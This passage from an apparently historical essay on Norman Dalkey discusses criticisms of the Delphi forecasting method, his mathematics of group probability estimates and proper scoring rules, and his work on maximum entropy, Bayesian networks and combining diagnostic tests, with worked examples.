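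Using students is a less serious weakness than it first appears if Sackman was right that experts and lay people make similar forecasts. He reviewed several studies that found this, including one for Bell Canada that compared 26 specialists with 25 housewives. He also asked his own graduate students to rank the automation forecasts from the Gordon–Helmer study by expected date, and their rankings typically correlated at about 0.70 with the original panel's. If experts and others differ so little on such questions, experiments on students are a fair guide to expert panels, but it is also harder to justify convening experts.

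### Sackman's case against Delphi

Sackman recommended that institutions stop using conventional Delphi until researchers had validated it. He judged it by the American Psychological Association's standards for tests, which require evidence about who took part, how consistent the results are and whether they match outcomes. Most Delphi studies did not provide this. Organisers often chose experts for convenience and gave them vague one-sentence descriptions of future events, and they seldom checked the forecasts afterwards. Sackman admitted that he had not surveyed every application of Delphi and that his conclusion about their results was "suggested, but not proven".

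Sackman also thought the consensus was false. In an experiment by the psychologist Muzafer Sherif, people in a dark room watched a fixed point of light that seemed to move. When they heard one another's estimates of the movement, their answers soon converged. Sackman argued that Delphi participants converge in much the same way when they receive a median. Dayé also argues in his history that convergence is not consensus. Participants can end with similar numbers without having accepted the same reasons, as in the bombing exercise.

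This is a sound objection to treating the final spread as a measure of agreement. It is a weaker objection to using the median as an estimate, because conformity can sometimes make a group more accurate, as the example of the holdouts and swingers shows. Dalkey himself had warned about excessive convergence five years before Sackman's report.

Sackman was less careful with some of the details. He criticised Dalkey for using answers given after feedback to calculate how consistent people's accuracy was, but the coefficients, between 0.4 and 0.6, came from the first round. He also complained that Delphi encourages snap judgments, after spending an average of 19 seconds on each of 207 questions as a member of a Bell Canada panel. In Dalkey's experiments on time limits, students did best with about 30 seconds per question and slightly worse with one or two minutes. Dalkey wrote that this did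 not show the best time for more complex forecasts, the kind that worried Sackman. But Dalkey presumed that extra thinking would bring diminishing returns for those forecasts too, and probably sooner than people normally suppose.

Meanwhile, supporters of Delphi were describing it in broader terms. In *The Delphi Method: Techniques and Applications* (1975), a handbook to which Dalkey contributed, Linstone and Turoff defined Delphi as a way of structuring communication so that a group can deal with a complex problem. They called its design and use "more of an art than a science". A method defined this way can be useful without improving anyone's estimates, but Dalkey's experiments then don't prove its value.

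There are few validation studies of Delphi's accuracy, and many of them omit important details of their conditions, according to *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, which presents a later review by Gene Rowe and George Wright of Delphi as a forecasting tool. Khodyakov (2023) says Delphi is now used to explore whether a diverse group of chosen experts agree, often where empirical evidence is lacking. Dalkey's overconvergence result matters most for this use, because the feedback produces some of the agreement that the organisers are trying to detect.

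## What did Dalkey work on at UCLA?

At UCLA Dalkey worked mostly on how to make a defensible estimate when people know only some of the relevant probabilities. He came to this problem from Delphi, which he was applying to opinions about values around 1970. For *Experimental Assessment of Delphi Procedures with Group Value Judgments*, Dalkey and Rourke (1971) asked two groups of UCLA students to list and rate what they considered important in higher education and in the quality of life. The groups' ratings were highly correlated, and feedback drew answers together about as much as it did on factual questions. Dalkey and Rourke concluded that Delphi suited value judgments too. But answers to factual questions had already converged more than their accuracy improved, and value judgments have no true answer to check the result against.

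Dalkey published a book on the subject, *Studies in the quality of life* (1972), with Rourke and two others. One of them, Ralph Lewis, recalled in a 1998 email that they wrote it at RAND in the late 1960s, and said he still thought it was great work.

### A theory of group estimation

The 1975 Delphi handbook includes three chapters by Dalkey. In another chapter, Irene Jillson, whom he advised on a study of drug policy, writes that he was in UCLA's Engineering Systems Department and that his work on Delphi was part of his research on decision theory. His most ambitious chapter, "Toward a Theory of Group Estimation", examines two assumptions behind Delphi: that expert judgment is a useful substitute when direct knowledge is lacking, and that a group's judgment is better than a typical member's.

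To test the first assumption, Dalkey wanted experts' track records. If an expert is realistic, about 70 per cent of the events they rate as 70 per cent likely will happen. Organisers who knew how far an expert's probabilities usually differed from the actual frequencies could correct them. But Dalkey knew of no detailed records for the kinds of experts and questions that mattered in practice. He also warned that experts might do worse than a coin toss on sufficiently difficult yes-or-no questions.

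Dalkey could prove a version of the second assumption. He graded an estimate by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. Under this score, a group estimate based on geometric means always does at least as well as the group's members do on average, although the best member may still beat it. Suppose one expert gives rain a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.5. The geometric means of their figures are about 0.67 for rain and 0.22 for no rain. These add up to less than 1, so the organisers scale them up to 0.75 and 0.25. If it rains, the group scores −0.29 and the two experts average −0.40. If it stays dry, the group scores −1.39 and the experts average −1.50, so the group is ahead by 0.11 in both cases.

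A bolder method treats each expert's estimate as separate evidence. If five experts all give an event a probability of two-thirds, averaging leaves the figure at two-thirds. But if the experts are realistic, their evidence is independent, and the event was initially as likely as not, the correct figure is 32/33, or about 97 per cent. Dalkey thought this was risky. Keeping experts apart, as Delphi does, doesn't make their evidence independent, because they may all have read the same book. He preferred averaging until researchers knew more about how experts' errors were related.

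He also proved that no formula for combining experts' probabilities can preserve all the ordinary rules of probability if it responds to every expert's figures. Suppose a project has to pass two stages. One expert gives it a 0.2 chance of passing the first and, if it does, a 0.8 chance of passing the second. Another expert gives the same figures in reverse. Both put the chance of overall success at 0.16, but averaging their figures gives 0.5 for each stage, which implies an overall chance of 0.25. Dalkey advised using group probabilities anyway and avoiding calculations that lead to contradictions, just as people use zero but do not divide by it.

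The chapter also raises the problem behind his later work. Someone may say that the probability of heads is one half for an ordinary coin they have often tossed, and say the same for an oddly shaped coin they have never tossed, although they know far less about the second coin. A single probability can't express this difference in knowledge. Dalkey considered assigning a probability to each possible probability, but those second-level probabilities could be just as uncertain.

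### In Judea Pearl's laboratory

By the 1980s Dalkey was in UCLA's computer science department. One of his papers gives his address as the Cognitive Systems Laboratory, directed by Judea Pearl, the computer scientist best known for developing Bayesian networks. Their interests had overlapped for some time. Dalkey's *Group Decision Analysis* (1976) cites a report on evaluating probabilistic forecasts that Pearl had written at UCLA the year before. A 1980 report by Dalkey on combining probability estimates is numbered CSL-8025, and a Pearl report from the same year, which the document archive Bitsavers lists, is CSL-8034. The shared prefix suggests that Dalkey was connected with the laboratory by 1980.

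Dalkey was therefore Pearl's colleague, and he later wrote about the limits of the networks Pearl was developing. They do not appear to have written a paper together.

Dalkey presented his ideas at the Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence meetings, which began in 1985. Many researchers there wanted to improve expert systems, programs meant to reason like specialists, such as a doctor diagnosing a disease from symptoms. These programs need far more probabilities than anyone has measured. Researchers disagreed about whether to fill the gaps with assumptions or a rule of inference, or to replace probability with a different measure of belief.

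Online copies of Dalkey's papers for these meetings are often dated 2013, but he wrote them decades earlier. The first, *Inductive Inference and the Representation of Uncertainty*, is from 1985.

### Choosing an estimate from incomplete knowledge

In that paper, Dalkey starts from a knowledge set, the set of all probability distributions compatible with what the analyst knows. If the analyst knows only that the odd coin lands heads between 60 and 90 per cent of the time, the set contains every probability of heads from 0.6 to 0.9. More information makes the set smaller, and complete information leaves a single distribution.

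A whole set is a poor guide to action, so Dalkey wanted a rule for choosing one member as a best guess. He first needed a way to grade guesses. A score S(Q,e) gives a grade to the estimate Q when the event e happens. The score is proper if, for any true distribution P and any estimate Q,

Σ P(e) S(Q,e) ≤ Σ P(e) S(P,e),

where Σ means adding up over all the possible events. In words, no estimate has a higher expected score than the true probabilities.

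One proper score, the quadratic score, is twice the probability given to the event that happens, minus the sum of the squares of all the probabilities. Suppose the chance of rain is 70 per cent. A forecaster who says so has an expected score of 0.58. One who claims that rain is certain scores 1 if it rains and −1 if it does not, for an expected score of 0.4. A score equal to the probability given to the event that happens is not proper, because the forecaster could raise the expected score from 0.58 to 0.7 by claiming that rain is certain.

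Dalkey also showed that any decision with known payoffs defines a proper score. The analyst takes the action that would be best if the estimate were correct, and the score is the resulting payoff. A rule that works for all proper scores therefore works for money or any other payoff.

His min-score rule selects the distribution in the knowledge set with the lowest expected score, calculated as if that distribution were true. Higher scores are better, but Dalkey chose the lowest because he wanted an estimate that would score at least as well, on average, as calculated.

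For the odd coin, the rule selects 0.6. If that estimate is correct, its average quadratic score is 0.52, and if the true probability of heads is 0.9, the average rises to 0.64. The midpoint, 0.75, would average 0.625 if it were correct, but it averages only 0.475 if the true probability is 0.6, and 0.775 if it is 0.9. The rule gives up some possible gain to guarantee an average score at least as high as the estimate implies.

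To prove this, let G(P,Q) be the expected score of the estimate Q when P is true, and let G(Q) be its expected score when Q itself is true. Suppose Q is the member of the knowledge set with the lowest G(Q), and P is any other member. Let R = aP + (1 − a)Q, where a is a small positive number. The set must be convex, meaning that it contains all such mixtures, so G(R) is at least G(Q). G(R) equals a·G(P,R) + (1 − a)·G(Q,R). Because the score is proper, G(Q,R) is at most G(Q), so G(P,R) must be at least G(Q). As a approaches 0, R approaches Q, so if the score changes continuously, G(P,Q) is also at least G(Q).

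The guarantee applies to average scores, and it does not hold if the analyst excludes the true distribution from the knowledge set.

With the logarithmic score, which Dalkey had used for groups, his min-score rule becomes the older rule of maximum entropy. An estimate's expected logarithmic score is the sum of Q(e) log Q(e). This sum is the negative of the estimate's entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory, so the distribution with the highest entropy has the lowest expected score. Other proper scores can lead to other estimates.

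The min-score rule also resembles a "game against nature", in which the analyst chooses an estimate and an imaginary opponent chooses the worst possible truth. Critics objected that nature is not a hostile opponent. Dalkey offered another justification, which assumes that extra information never reduces the value of what someone knows. A knowledge set then cannot be worth more than its least valuable member, since learning that this member was true would be extra information. For scores such as the quadratic and logarithmic, the min-score estimate guarantees exactly that value. Dalkey admitted that he could not prove the assumption for incomplete information, and put it forward as a postulate. Anyone willing to risk a bad result for a better average can still reasonably choose another rule.

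The min-score rule also has a problem with new evidence. Suppose a test detects 80 per cent of cases of a disease and gives a false alarm for 30 per cent of healthy people, but nobody knows how common the disease is. If about 27 per cent of the people tested have it, someone who tests positive has a one-half chance of having the disease. The knowledge set allows this possibility, so the rule gives an estimate of one half after a positive result. It gives the same estimate after a negative result, so the test appears useless.

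Dalkey's solution was to apply the rule to the whole information system, meaning the hypotheses, the possible observations and the joint probabilities that link them. The analyst chooses the system with the lowest expected score before seeing a result. This uses the test, but Dalkey pointed out the odd consequence that the best guess about how common the disease is depends on how many observations the analyst makes. Such a guess is hard to accept as a belief about the disease, although it may make sense as part of a cautious plan for using the tests.

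### Is it safe to assume independence?

A Bayesian network represents variables as points and direct influences as arrows. It saves work because the analyst supplies only the probabilities of each variable given the variables that point to it, then multiplies these to get the probability of any complete case. This is correct if variables without a direct link are independent in the ways the network implies.

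Dalkey hoped to show that the product was also a good estimate when nobody knew whether the independence assumptions were true. If the product had the highest entropy of all the distributions compatible with the inputs, his guarantee would apply to it. Researchers often cited a 1959 paper by P. M. Lewis for a result of this kind. In *Models vs. Inductive Inference for Dealing with Probabilistic Knowledge*, which appeared in a 1988 volume from the meetings, Dalkey showed that the result was wrong.

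His counterexample has two possible causes, each present half the time, and one effect. The effect always occurs if both causes are present, occurs half the time if only one is present, and never occurs if neither is. These facts don't determine how often the two causes occur together. The table compares the distribution in which the causes are independent with another that fits the same facts.

| Causes present | Chance of the effect | Probability if causes are independent | Probability in the other distribution |
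|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| First only | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Second only | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Neither | 0 | 1/4 | 1/6 |

The independent distribution has an entropy of 1.7329, and the other has 1.7918. Independence makes the causes as uncertain as possible. But the effect is uncertain only when exactly one cause is present, which happens two-thirds of the time under the other distribution and half the time under the independent one. The other distribution therefore adds more uncertainty about the effect than it removes about the causes.

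Someone who has good reason to think the causes are independent can still use the product, because independence is then part of what they know. The counterexample matters when they assume independence only because they have no information about it. Maximum entropy does not support that assumption here, because it gives a distribution in which the causes tend to occur separately, and reduces the probability that both are present from 25 to about 17 per cent.

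Dalkey had already shown that the product does have maximum entropy for a forest, where the connections between groups of variables form no loops. One response was to remove connections until a network became a forest, as the researcher John Lemmer had done. Dalkey saw the appeal, but pointed out that nobody had a way to measure how much information was lost.

He returned to the problem in *Entropy and Belief Networks*. The paper is undated but cites work from 1988, so he was at least 72 when he wrote it. He argued that the product's guarantee is almost as strong as maximum entropy's, because its expected logarithmic score is the same for every distribution compatible with the inputs. He concluded that the network's conditional independence assumptions were "not risky".

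This is an overstatement, because the argument requires the full joint probabilities within each group of variables, including how often the causes occur together. Analysts who build a network often know only how likely the effect is for each combination of causes, as in Dalkey's own counterexample. In that example, the product's expected score is −1.733 if the causes are independent but −1.848 if the other distribution is true.

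### Combining two tests

Dalkey made more progress on a related problem, in which someone has two sources of evidence but doesn't know how they are correlated. He addressed it in *The Inductive Logic of Information Systems*, which mentions the 1988 presidential election as a future event. He ranked one information system above another only if its expected score was at least as high under every proper score. For yes-or-no hypotheses, he proved that any two systems have a unique least informative combination, which is the lowest-ranked of all the systems that are at least as good as both.

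Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 50 per cent chance of having a condition. Test A detects 80 per cent of cases and has a false-alarm rate of 30 per cent. Test B detects 60 per cent and has a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent. Dalkey's method combines them by plotting each test as a point, with the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the detection rate on the vertical axis, and drawing straight lines from (0, 0) to B at (0.1, 0.6), then to A at (0.3, 0.8), then to (1, 1). Each line represents one outcome of the combined test. Its height is the probability of that outcome if the patient has the condition, and its width is the probability if the patient does not.

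| Outcome | Probability if the condition is present | Probability if it is absent | Resulting chance of the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 0.1 | 86% |
| Second | 0.2 | 0.2 | 50% |
| Third | 0.2 | 0.7 | 22% |

If test A were positive for everyone who tested positive on B, the doctor would see two positives, a positive on A alone, or two negatives. The expected quadratic score is 0.5 with no test, about 0.626 with test A, about 0.637 with test B and about 0.659 with both.

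If the doctor assumed that the tests were independent given the patient's condition, two positives would raise the chance of the condition to 94 per cent instead of 86. The assumption promises an expected score of 0.710, but if the tests actually overlap as described, it delivers only 0.642. The cautious combination earns 0.659 in that case and 0.694 if the tests are independent. (A positive on B alone is impossible in the overlapping case. If it does happen, the doctor can answer 50 per cent without losing the guarantee.)

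Dalkey said the cautious combination is better than either test alone whether the doctor cares about "money, fame, or the welfare of the patient". He called the system a logic because its operations for combining information systems resemble those of ordinary logic, although it has no equivalent of "not". Its conclusions are also less certain than logical ones. The combination may not describe how the tests are really related, but it performs at least as well as predicted.

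The full logic covers only yes-or-no hypotheses, and Dalkey acknowledged that most systems of interest to AI researchers had more than two possible answers. When a doctor is choosing among five diseases, for example, two tests may have no single least informative combination. Dalkey's fallback was to choose one score, such as the logarithmic score, and find the combination with the lowest expected score. The guarantee then holds for that score but not for every possible payoff.

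### What later researchers took up

In *Entropy and Belief Networks*, Dalkey called the network product the "standard model". He also tried a variant that gave better scores in many cases, but it did not preserve the conditional probabilities the analyst had supplied. He doubted it would be useful for representing causes.

His more general idea, that maximum entropy is one case of a cautious rule based on proper scores, closely resembles later work in statistics. *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* (2004) combines maximum entropy, scoring rules and games in one general theory. It defines a different kind of entropy for each decision problem and, like Dalkey's 1985 paper, converts decisions into proper scores. Both drew on an older literature about games against nature and maximum entropy, so the similarity does not show that the later theory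 came from his work.
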